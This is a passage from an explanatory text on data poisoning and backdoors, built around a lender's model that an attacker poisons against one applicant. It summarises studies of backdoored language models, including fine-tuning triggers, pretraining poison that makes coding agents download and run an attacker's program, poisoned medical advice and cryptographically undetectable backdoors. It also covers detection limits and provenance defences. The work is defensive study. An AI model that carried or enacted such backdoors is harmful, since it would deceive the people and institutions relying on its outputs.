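An automatic defence that repeatedly discards the training records the model fits worst can increase the damage from poisoning. Once the poison outweighs the genuine records in a subgroup, the model fits the genuine ones worst, so the defence discards them. In tests on faces, the defence increased the damage in 37% to 42% of subgroups and reduced it in 36% to 50%.

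### Tasks and phrases as triggers in language models

A lender might also use a large language model, a neural network that learns to continue text, to read applications and draft recommendations. Marta's name would then be part of the input. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. They then train it on smaller, selected sets of examples to make it useful. An attacker can tamper with pretraining by publishing web pages, and with the later training by offering a poisoned dataset for download.

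In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) studied the second stage by fine-tuning 12 public models on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the models to insert chosen content, such as a particular year or country, whenever they did one kind of writing task. The task was in effect the trigger, since there was no special phrase.

In the main experiment, the task was to write a poem from a title. The chosen content appeared in 38.8% of outputs on average across all models and versions of the poison. For 11 of the 12 models, the most effective version succeeded more than 70% of the time. On other tasks, the chosen content appeared in about 0.5% of outputs.

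The researchers also gave every model three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning before and after fine-tuning. Over the 36 pairs of model and test, scores changed by an average of 1.0 percentage point. The largest change was an improvement of 3.4 points. Nearly half of the changes were improvements, as one would expect from random variation. Because the comparison was with models that had not been fine-tuned, the changes also include the effects of the 1,000 ordinary examples.

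The attack's success depends heavily on how the developer trains the model. These results come from a popular method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. When Sun and colleagues retrained all the weights of three models, the average success rate fell from 43.1% to 4.7%.

Poison added during pretraining has to survive everything the developer does afterwards to work. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested four attacks with different aims, poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. Three still had a measurable effect after the models had been trained as chatbots. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data. About 250 documents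 compromised models of every size tested, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether such a backdoor could lead to a harmful action. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then trained the models on clean data to carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make a model issue a command that downloads and runs a program the attacker chose. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the model would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, and such paths would appear naturally on that company's machines.

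With the company name as the trigger, the largest model had a success rate of 92.7%. With the rare string, the rate was 10.5%. These figures depend on how the researchers counted. They ran each of about 1,000 prompts 32 times and recorded a success if at least one of the 32 outputs contained the harmful command. If every output has the same chance $q$ of containing it, independently of the others, the chance of a success is

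$$1-(1-q)^{32},$$

which reaches 92.7% when $q$ is only about 8%. If $q$ differs between prompts, the average chance per output could be anywhere from 8% to 92.7%. Counting any of 32 makes sense for an attacker who can wait through many attempts. A lender that runs the model once on Marta's application produces one output, so her risk depends on $q$.

The researchers counted false activations per output. The poisoned models produced the harmful command in 0.0% of outputs on a standard set of ordinary prompts, and in at most 0.06% on versions of the test tasks without the trigger. A rate of 0.06% would be at most 1.9% of prompts under the any-of-32 rule, still far below 92.7%. Models trained without poison never produced the command. General ability was also unaffected. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

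### Poisoned medical advice

In medicine, a model can give harmful advice on one topic and still do well in examinations. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned several models on hospital notes paired with harmful recommendations. GPT-4o recommended vaccination for 99.5% of patients when trained on good advice and for 20.4% when trained on the poisoned advice. Recommendations of a dangerous drug combination rose from 0.5% to 60.2%.

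They then tested GPT-4o on three sets of medical questions. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers after fine-tuning on good advice, then the percentage after fine-tuning on poisoned advice.

| Aim of the poison | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage vaccination | 81.9 → 78.9 | 73.6 → 69.9 | 64.3 → 62.3 |
| Recommend a dangerous drug combination | 80.8 → 80.2 | 73.1 → 71.7 | 67.7 → 61.2 |
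| Recommend unnecessary tests | 80.2 → 81.5 | 72.4 → 72.7 | 61.6 → 64.3 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the poison had little or no effect on general medical ability, which fits most of the results in their table. But scores fell by 6.5 points on PubMedQA and 3.7 points on MedMCQA, each more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A hospital could notice drops of that size by comparing the model with a clean version, but victims of an attack usually don't have one. Even with that comparison, the hospital could not tell from the scores that the problem was vaccination.

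The attack also needed far more poisoned data than Marta's attacker has. The researchers fine-tuned the models in the table only on poisoned examples, and the harmful behaviour weakened when they mixed in good ones.

An attacker with access to the weights doesn't need poisoned data here either. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. They tested 1,025 false statements, and the models repeated the errors even when the questions were reworded. The edits did not change a standard measure of how well the models predict ordinary text. The method is less dependable than the face-recognition edits. When the researchers inserted false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing examination into a newer model, the model changed its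 answers to 36.0% of the questions.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) used further pretraining to replace general-knowledge facts, such as the capital of France, with false ones. When 10% of the additional training examples were false, the models came to prefer the false answer for 5% to 9% of questions. This rose to 27% to 33% of questions with 50% false examples, and to above 55% with 90% or more. The models also got worse at a test of common-sense reasoning.

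### From a topic to a person

None of these language-model attacks targets an individual. The poisoned medical models gave bad advice about vaccines to patients in general, and the models in *PoisonForge* inserted their content into poems for any user. Some of that content was a person's name, but the name was part of the output and did not trigger the attack.

The company-name trigger is the closest to a personal name, because both are short strings that can appear in the input without the attacker putting them there. The backdoor worked about equally well on file paths that had appeared in the poisoned data and on paths that had not (92.2% and 92.0% after the first stage of later training), so the models had learned to respond to the name rather than to particular paths. A model could plausibly learn a similar rule about "Marta" followed by her surname.

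That flexibility might also spread the harm to people with the same or a similar name. Hu and colleagues measured false activation on ordinary computer tasks, which is an easier test than telling namesakes apart. Their backdoor produced a fixed command, which is closer to a one-word refusal than to a recommendation that gives believable reasons for refusing Marta. They leave open whether more adaptable behaviour would survive later training as well.

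The length of an application may be another obstacle. In *PoisonForge*, the average success rate was 38.8% for the task whose inputs averaged 3 words and 12.3% for one whose inputs averaged 56 words. Sun and colleagues think longer inputs constrain the model's output more. A loan application is longer still, and Marta's name is a small part of it.

The success rates of attacks on topics and tasks are therefore weak evidence of how often an attack on one person would work. The benchmark results apply better to attacks on one person. If a model can give thousands of patients bad advice about vaccines while its examination scores barely change, the same examinations are even less likely to reveal a change that affects one patient.

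The experiment on census records is the most relevant one for a lender whose model reads a table of figures. It shows that about 100 false labels can change the model's answers for many members of a group of 50, but not that an attacker could change the answer for one member without affecting the rest.

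## Why tests on a population miss the change

When the lender tests its finished model on the 10,000 past loans it set aside, it isn't looking for Marta in particular. Suppose the poison has changed the model's answer for a share $e$ of the people who might apply, and treat the test cases as a random sample of those people. Each test case falls outside the changed share with probability $1-e$, so the chance that $n$ test cases include at least one changed case is

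$$1-(1-e)^n .$$

If Marta is the only person affected among a million applicants, $e$ is one in a million.

| Share of people whose answer changed | Chance that 10,000 test cases include one | Test cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 3,000,000 |

These figures assume independent draws, which can pick the same person twice. A lender that sampled its million applicants without repeats would still need 950,000 of them for a 95% chance of including Marta. The lender's actual test uses past loans, which don't include her file, so its chance of including a changed case is probably below 1%. It includes one only if some past borrower's file resembles hers closely enough to get the same wrong answer.

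Even if the test includes a changed case, the lender may not notice it. A model with 92% accuracy already makes 800 errors on 10,000 cases, and one more error lowers its accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Accuracy also varies by chance from one random test set to another. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

for a model with accuracy $a$. That is 0.27 points for the lender's model, and it would be 0.22 points for a model with 95% accuracy. For a drop of one in a million to reach twice the standard error, the lender would need about 300 billion test cases.

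Real attacks often change other answers too, but this may not help the lender much to detect an attack. The feature-collision attack on pictures of dogs and fish lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on average. At the lender, a drop of that size would mean 20 extra errors in 10,000 cases, less than one standard error.

### What other checks would catch

A larger test set would reveal attacks with enough side effects. With about 74,000 test cases, a 0.2-point drop in accuracy would be twice the standard error, so a lender that knew the accuracy of a clean model could notice the drop. But this lender has only 60,000 finished loans in total, and it gets more only as borrowers repay or default.

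The lender could also score subgroups separately, which would expose many subpopulation attacks. In census records, these attacks raised the error rate in the worst-hit clusters by about 34 points. For a group of 50 test cases at 92% accuracy, the standard error is only 3.8 points, so the lender would notice a rise that large if it checked the right group.

Dividing people into ever smaller groups does not solve the problem of detecting a change to one person's outcome. A single changed answer in a group of $m$ people moves the group's accuracy, $a$, by $1/m$, while the standard error is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/m}$. At 92% accuracy, the change exceeds twice the standard error only in groups of three or fewer. The test set still has to include someone like Marta, and the lender has to pick out her group. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million possible groups, and many of those would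 have low accuracy by chance.

Fairness metrics compare groups' approval rates or error rates. They could catch an attack on a group they cover, but if half of the test cases are women, one extra refusal changes women's approval rate by only 0.02 points. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) show how many individual changes a fairness audit can miss. They kept the model and the records the same and changed only the precision of the arithmetic. Across four tasks, one of them based on California mortgage applications, a faster, less precise setting changed 41 of a language model's 204,204 decisions on one processor and 39 on another. No verdict changed in their preplanned audits. When they weighted the records to represent the population, one gap between groups crossed the limit of 0.05, but it had started at 0.04999.

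Choosing a model for its fairness does not determine each person's outcome either. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) compared six models with similar accuracy and group fairness. For many of the 200 people in the test set, the prediction depended heavily on which model made it.

The lender can compare the new model with the previous one without knowing outcomes, so it can run both on all one million applicants and be sure of including Marta. However, models also disagree when neither has been poisoned. Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, study predictive churn, the share of cases on which a model and its replacement differ. If the old model is 90% accurate and the new one 91%, churn can be anywhere from 1%, if the new model only corrects some of the old one's errors, to 19%, if the two never err on the same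 case.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a result that independently trained models typically disagree roughly as often as they make mistakes. At 92% accuracy, the two models would disagree on about 80,000 of the million applicants. If they approve similar numbers of people, about 40,000 applicants would go from approval to refusal, and Marta would be one of them. If the old model also learned from the altered records, it may have refused her too, and then the comparison would not show her.

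Comparing two models is far more informative when they should be identical, such as a downloaded network and its publisher's original. With strict arithmetic, Zhang and Chu found no changes in the 204,204 decisions on any of three processors. With the coarser setting, harmless changes occurred at a rate of about 200 per million decisions, enough to hide one deliberate change.

The lender could also test Marta's own file. Running it through the model again would produce the same refusal, and there is no repayment record to check that refusal against. The lender needs an independent decision to compare it with, perhaps from a loan officer who hasn't seen the model's output or from a model trained on data the attacker could not reach. A second model trained on the same altered records could repeat the error.

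Disagreement from an independent model does not prove poisoning. Suppose one applicant in a million is a victim, and a second model would approve 4% of the applicants the first refuses. If the second model approves Marta, whom the first refused, the probability that she is a victim rises from one in a million to about one in 40,000. That probability would be much higher if the lender already had other evidence of tampering.

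This check is easy for some systems. Marta can give a face recognition system two photographs of herself, and everyone knows they should match. If the system repeatedly fails to match clear photographs of her, it has a fault that affects her, whatever the cause.

### Average accuracy and individual predictions

Some defences come with a proven limit on what an attacker can do. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) distinguishes two guarantees for a method in which models trained on different parts of the data vote on each answer. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on the model's accuracy on a test set under any attack within the budget. Certified fraction is the share of test cases that the model classifies correctly and that have their own guarantee against every such attack.

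Their example has two test cases. Suppose the model classifies both correctly, and the attacker can change either answer but not both at once. At least one answer will stay correct whatever the attacker does, so the certified accuracy is 50%. But the attacker could choose either case, so neither is guaranteed to stay correct, and the fraction of cases certified individually is 0%.

The difference lies in the order of two operations. Let $h_{D'}(x)$ be the model's answer for $x$ after training on $D'$, let $A_k(D)$ again contain the training sets within the attacker's budget, and suppose there are $m$ test cases. The best possible guarantees are then

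$$\text{certified accuracy} = \min_{D' \in A_k(D)} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[h_{D'}(x_i)=y_i],$$

$$\text{certified fraction} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \min_{D' \in A_k(D)} \mathbf{1}[h_{D'}(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For certified accuracy, the attacker has to choose one poisoned training set for all the test cases. For certified fraction, the attacker can choose a different one for each person. If an attacker could change any one of a million correct answers, but only one at a time, certified accuracy would be 99.9999% and certified fraction would still be zero.

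The gap can be much smaller in practice. In one test on CIFAR-10 with a budget of one record, Wang and colleagues found a certified accuracy of 68.79% and a certified fraction of 67.85%. They found no gap on handwritten digits. Their method needs a lot of computation to calculate certified accuracy, and they made this comparison only for a budget of one. Marta needs to know whether she has a pointwise certificate, which neither percentage shows.

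A guarantee that holds on average may not hold for each person, even when nobody has tampered with the data. Some statistical methods give each person a range of predictions and guarantee that the range contains the truth for, say, 90% of people. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out that exact guarantees of this kind for each individual are impossible without assumptions about the population. A pointwise certificate guarantees less. It shows that the attacker could not have changed the answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

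### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The lender could also examine the model, but a dishonest trainer can sometimes make this useless. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The bank's random checks confirm that the classifier is accurate but miss its behaviour on rare inputs. The firm can then sell applicants a small change to their files that guarantees approval, such as different final digits in the loan amount.

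Proofs for two situations show that no efficient test can find certain backdoors of this kind. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions about which problems are hard to solve.

In the black-box version, the bank can submit inputs and read the answers but cannot look inside the model. The firm can add the backdoor to any model, provided that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). The backdoor uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. An added component treats one part of each application as a signature on the rest and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the tampered and original models differ. Someone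 who reads the model's code may still notice the component, since this version doesn't hide it.

In the white-box version, the bank can see everything, including the weights and the training data. This result covers only certain networks with one hidden layer, whose first weights are random and stay fixed during training. The firm follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but hides a secret pattern in the random numbers. For one type of network, distinguishing these numbers from properly generated ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. For another type, the proof relies on how hard it is to find a hidden group of points, all connected to each other, in a large random graph. Checking that the firm performed every training step correctly would not help the bank unless it also checked where the random numbers came from.

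Retraining is not a reliable fix either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to modify any neural network so that it gives the same answers but no longer changes under further training by gradient descent.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the white-box result to networks with many layers and strengthen it, so that even someone with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the tampered models from untampered ones. Their construction requires a fixed random first layer that reduces the number of values, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in one of the 2022 white-box constructions, someone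 without the secret key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the backdoor provides.

These backdoors do not match the attack on Marta, because they need a dishonest trainer and someone who can edit the input, while Marta's attacker can only alter 50 training records. There is also a proof that poisoned labels alone cannot hide a rule as well as cryptography can. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that if ordinary training can learn the attacker's rule from labelled examples, a defender with the same number of examples can run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way.

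Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that both depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's recovery of the rule rose together when the rule was easy to learn, but neither rose above chance when the rule was designed to be hard to learn.

The proof does not give the lender a way to detect a backdoor. To recover the rule, the lender needs examples of inputs that trigger it and inputs that don't. If the rule affects only Marta, the lender has no such examples until it suspects her case. The proof also does not cover poison whose inputs the attacker specially designed, as in many clean-label attacks.

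### With the suspect file in hand

Once Marta complains, the lender can check whether someone changed the model's answer for her file, instead of searching the whole model for a fault. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this easier problem as a game between an attacker and a defender.

1. The attacker chooses a population of inputs and an original function $f$ from a known class of yes-or-no functions.
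2. A random draw from the population selects the trigger, $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses another function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but it may differ from $f$ on at most a share $e$ of the population.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

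The defender can inspect the whole function and see its answers on as many random inputs as needed. In Marta's case, $f$ is the model that clean data would have produced, $f^*$ is the poisoned model and $x^*$ is her file. The game allows any change to the model, however the attacker made it.

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. With two features, a straight boundary can divide three suitably placed points in all eight possible ways, but it can't do this for any set of four, so its VC dimension is 3. A weighted sum of 30 features plus a constant has a VC dimension of 31. For neural networks, the VC dimension grows with the number of weights and can be very large.

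If $d$ is the VC dimension, Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning, with unlimited computing power, is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,e)\right).$$

$\Theta(d\,e)$ stands for a quantity between two fixed multiples of $d\,e$. The defender almost always wins when $d\,e$ is small, but may do no better than guess when it is large.

The proof uses a voting detector. It draws about $1/(5e)$ random inputs, records the suspect model's answers, and uses only those answers to predict the answer for the suspect file. It repeats this many times with new random inputs and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the result differs from the model's answer for that file, the detector reports tampering.

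For Marta, each batch would contain about 200,000 inputs. The lender can draw them all from its million applications because the detector doesn't need known repayment outcomes. By the formula at the start of this section, a batch has only an 18% chance of including a changed case, so most of the detector's predictions would be based only on unaltered answers, even though the tampered model produced every answer.

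The proof also limits the detector's error rates. With a weighted sum of 30 features, it would wrongly report tampering for at most about 0.03% of random applicants, or 310 in a million, far fewer than the 40,000 refusals from comparing two models. It would miss at most about 0.06% of random targets if it took enough votes. But these limits apply only if the clean and poisoned models are both weighted sums and the poison changed no more than one answer in a million. The straight boundary of a weighted sum can rarely single out one person so precisely.

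A neural network could single her out more easily, but its VC dimension might exceed a million, and then the formula guarantees nothing better than chance. A class that can produce every combination of answers for $d$ people includes functions with no pattern. If the attacker starts with one of those and changes one person's answer, the others' answers give no clue to the original. Trained networks usually follow patterns, so a defender might do better than in this worst case.

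Computing time is another obstacle. The predictor used in the proof takes exponential time to run, though Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient detector exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. For general circuits, which are programs built from simple logical operations, they prove that no efficient detector can do noticeably better than guessing, even if the attacker changed only one input and the defender is given that input.

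The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that efficient obfuscation is possible. Obfuscation rewrites a program without changing its behavior, so that nobody can efficiently tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random, changes one answer and obfuscates the result. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, although a dishonest firm might build it on purpose. They note that a defender with the secret key behind the original function could easily find the change, so knowing how someone built a model can make an otherwise impossible check easy.

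Some simple models allow a much faster check. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the path an input takes determines the output. To change the output for very few inputs, an attacker usually has to put the target at the end of an unusually long path. A random input rarely reaches such a path in an honestly trained tree of moderate size, so the defender only has to measure the length of the target's path. The proof assumes that all combinations of answers are equally likely, which is not true of real loan applicants.

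Another approach avoids asking the model about Marta's file at all. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without detecting it. The idea is easiest to see with a score that is a plain weighted sum without a constant. The defender adds a random file $r$ to Marta's file $x_t$ and uses the fact that

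$$s(x_t) = s(x_t + r) - s(r).$$

A rule that affects only Marta's exact file changes neither of the scores on the right. This kind of defence requires the true answers to follow a suitable pattern, such as a nearly linear one, and loan repayments may not follow such a pattern.

### A victim the attacker chose

The trigger in the game is random, but Marta's attacker chose her. Christiano and colleagues require a random trigger because the game would otherwise be too easy for the attacker, who could start with a function that already treats one input as an exception and then remove the exception. The defender could not tell which version was the original.

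The assumption is reasonable if the attacker had a grudge against Marta that had nothing to do with her file. The attacker cannot design the original model around her, because the lender trains it honestly on clean data. Relative to that model, her file could then be much like a random draw from the population.

Applying the detector's guarantee to one person is less reasonable if the attacker looked for an easy victim, because the guarantee is an average over people. A miss rate of 0.06% could mean that the detector misses every attack on 620 particular people in a million, and an attacker who can work out who they are will choose one of them. People with unusual files are likely candidates, because other applicants' answers are a poor guide to theirs. An applicant who poisons the data to get a loan can also adjust the application to suit the attack.

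The assumption fails completely if a dishonest firm decides to harm Marta before it builds the model. The firm then controls both the original function and the change, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

### The best any training method can do

The voting detector adapts a proof from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022). In their setting, the training records and one target are drawn at random. The attacker sees all of them and can replace a share $\eta$ of the training records. The learner doesn't know who the target is. Hanneke and colleagues ask what share of targets the attacker can make the learner get wrong, even when the learner uses the best possible training method.

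If some function in the class classifies everyone correctly, the best achievable error is $\Theta(\eta d)$, where $d$ is again the VC dimension. Marta's attacker can alter 0.1% of the records, so for a weighted sum of 30 features $\eta d$ is 3.1%. The constants in the theorem's upper and lower limits are far apart, so $\eta d$ shows how the risk grows with the attacker's budget and the model's flexibility, but not the risk's actual size. The lower limit also applies to the worst population for the learner, and real applicants may be easier to protect.

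This error rate differs from the drop in accuracy after an attack. If the attacker could change the answer for any one of 31,000 people in a million but chooses only Marta, accuracy on the test set changes by only one in a million. The test doesn't show that the other 30,999 people were equally exposed, because their answers are still correct.

Hanneke and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a wrong answer under attack. The model might have been wrong without any poison, or its answer might be unstable, meaning that the attacker can change it. A lending model that refuses everyone is perfectly stable, since no poison can change Marta's outcome, but it is useless. A good method needs both stability and a low error rate without poison.

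Loan data don't meet the assumption of a perfect function, because borrowers with identical files can have different outcomes. Hanneke and colleagues show that for any training method that doesn't use chance, there are populations in which an attacker can at least double the error of the best function in the class. If the best function's error is near one half, the attacker can make the method wrong almost every time. The proof applies when the attacker's budget is somewhat above $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training records. For the lender's 50,000 records, that is about 0.45%, more than the 0.1% that Marta's attacker controls.

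Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, show that training methods can do better against targeted poisoning by using randomness. In the lender's crude model from earlier, seven false labels lowered the repayment rate in Marta's group from 80% to 68%, just below the 70% cutoff for approval. If the probability of approval instead rose steadily from zero at a repayment rate of 60% to one at 80%, the same seven labels would leave her with a 42% chance of approval rather than none.

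If the learner uses randomness as well as possible, the extra error an attacker can cause is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d\eta}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the attacker can see the random numbers the learner will use. For a weighted sum of 30 features and a budget of 0.1%, $\sqrt{d\eta}$ is about 18 percentage points, which is much too large for the theorem to give the lender a useful guarantee. The gradual rule also has a drawback when nobody attacks, because it would give applicants from a group with a 70% repayment rate only an even chance of a loan, whereas the old rule would have approved all of them.

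## Checking where training data came from and what is in it

The harm an attacker can do, even to the best training method, depends on the share of the training records the attacker can alter. The lender can try to reduce that share before it trains anything, by limiting who can change its records and by looking for altered ones. It has a better chance of finding the attack here than in a test of the finished model. Marta is one applicant in a million, but her attacker altered 50 of the 50,000 training records, or one in a thousand. If the lender examines a random share $f$ of the records, the chance that they include at least one altered record is about

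$$1-(1-f)^{50}.$$

Examining 500 records gives a chance of about 40%, and examining 2,900 gives 95%.

These figures assume that the examiner recognises an altered record. Comparing a borrower's recorded income with a payslip exposes a false figure, unless the payslip is false too. Altered photographs are much harder to recognise. *SAGE* cites a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that paired an altered picture with a correct label. If the lender's examiners recognised only 14% of altered records, they would have to check about 20,800 records for the same 95% chance.

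### Sources and write access

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and whether it has changed. The lender starts this record by listing its data sources and everyone who could add or change data in each one. Suppose it finds the following.

| Source | Training records | Who could change them before training |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's own loan system | 38,000 | 25 loan officers, each for their own customers; 4 database administrators, for everyone |
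| A smaller lender that it bought | 9,000 | The smaller lender's former staff; the contractor who converted the files |
| Loan brokers | 3,000 | 100 brokers, each for the loans they arranged |

The list shows how many records each person could have poisoned. If the busiest broker arranged 45 loans, no broker acting alone could have altered 50 records, while any of the four administrators could have altered thousands. Access also differs by field. A broker enters the applicant's income and debts, but the repayment label comes from the lender's payment ledger, so a dishonest broker could falsify inputs but not labels. The list does not stop an attack, and it does not rule out that several people worked together or that someone used a stolen password.

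Models and datasets the lender downloads belong on the list too. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can make AI coding agents run an attacker's code.

A trustworthy source can still supply wrong labels. Developers of malware detectors often take their labels from antivirus software. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, studied what happens when an attacker submits files that antivirus software labels wrongly. They chose 60 programs as targets, half of them malicious and half harmless. For each target, they added about 100 wrongly labelled files to the training data, or 0.06% of the total. Eight detectors trained on the result misclassified 92.08% of the targets on average, even though the labels combined the verdicts of 13 antivirus programs. The detectors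 misclassified 87.5% of the harmless targets, whose position resembles Marta's.

The detectors' average score on clean test files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points, and even with the best of six defences, 82.14% of the attacks succeeded. The researchers attacked all 60 targets at once, so the poison totalled about 3.7% of the training data. They added the files to the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would need a developer to collect them.

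A debt collector who reports defaults to the lender has the same role as the antivirus programs. The lender can compare all 41,000 labels for its own loans and the brokers' with its payment ledger by computer, which would catch every false label unless the attacker had also changed the ledger. For the 9,000 loans from the lender it bought, it may have only the labels that came with the files. It could ask for old bank statements, or train a second model without those loans and see whether Marta's outcome changes.

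### Fixing and hashing a snapshot

Loan records keep changing as borrowers pay and staff correct mistakes, so the lender copies the data on a fixed date and computes a cryptographic hash of the copy. The hash is a short string of characters, whatever the size of the file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the hash still matches on the day of training, the data have not changed since they were copied.

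The value of checking where training data came from is clearest when a dataset's publisher doesn't distribute the data itself. Because of cost, privacy or copyright, the curators of many large picture collections publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. A picture can change between listing and download. For example, anyone can buy an expired web domain and decide what later users receive from it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned pictures.

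The researchers bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets and served no pictures from them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had carried out such an attack and found none. In a simulation on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's pictures (0.00025%) without changing any captions. This changed the classification of one chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

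Curators can prevent this attack by publishing a hash of every picture, so that users can discard any download that doesn't match. The curators of six datasets now do this, after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The hashes help only if they cover the pictures themselves and users check them. The curators of LAION-5B at first published hashes only of the web addresses and captions. Two older collections of faces already came with hashes, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each could verify them.

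Strict matching also discards many pictures that nobody has tampered with. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Resizing a picture or saving it in another format changes its hash. A perceptual hash still matches after such small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture that matches too. Neither kind of hash helps if the picture was already poisoned when the curator computed the hash, or if the curator is dishonest.

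Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism quickly, but a false edit made just before the site copies an article into a snapshot stays in that snapshot for good. Attackers can time their edits because the site copies articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of the English articles, though this estimate ignores measures such as bans. They recommend copying articles in random order, or holding a snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. Holding it for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors undo in time from 50% to 90%.

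A loan officer could enter false figures the evening before the lender takes a snapshot of its records for training, then correct them the next morning. The lender could hold the snapshot for a month, apply only corrections backed by documents, and look closely at any record changed shortly before the snapshot and changed back soon after. This rules out brief alterations and later tampering with the data, but false figures that stay in the system remain in the training data.

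### Signing datasets and models

An attacker who can replace the data may be able to replace the published hash too. A digital signature prevents this. The person responsible for the snapshot signs the list of hashes with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the list is the one that person signed. The attacker would need the secret key to sign a new list.

Publishers can sign a model in the same way, by listing the hashes of its weights, settings and code and signing the list. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a specification for signing models. If Marta's lender downloads a face-recognition network to check applicants' identity, a valid signature from the publisher shows that nobody edited the weights after the publisher signed them. Signing doesn't protect the lender if it accepts an "improved" version signed by a stranger,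 so the lender has to decide in advance whose signatures it will accept.

A valid signature shows only that a record has not changed since signing, so the record may already have been inaccurate when it was signed. If an administrator altered 50 loan files in March and the head of data signed the snapshot in April, every later check of the signature would succeed. Signing both a dataset and a model also does not prove that the model was trained on that dataset.

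### Logging changes and keeping what retraining needs

Between the snapshot and training, the lender's programs convert currencies, delete duplicates, fill in missing figures and divide the 60,000 loans into training and test sets. Someone could alter 50 records during any of these steps. For each step, the lender logs the hashes of the input and output data, the exact program and settings, and who ran it. An auditor can then repeat the step and compare hashes. This rules out changes made by hand between the logged steps, but it doesn't detect a harmful instruction inside a logged program. An auditor will find that only by reading the program or comparing the records before and after the step.

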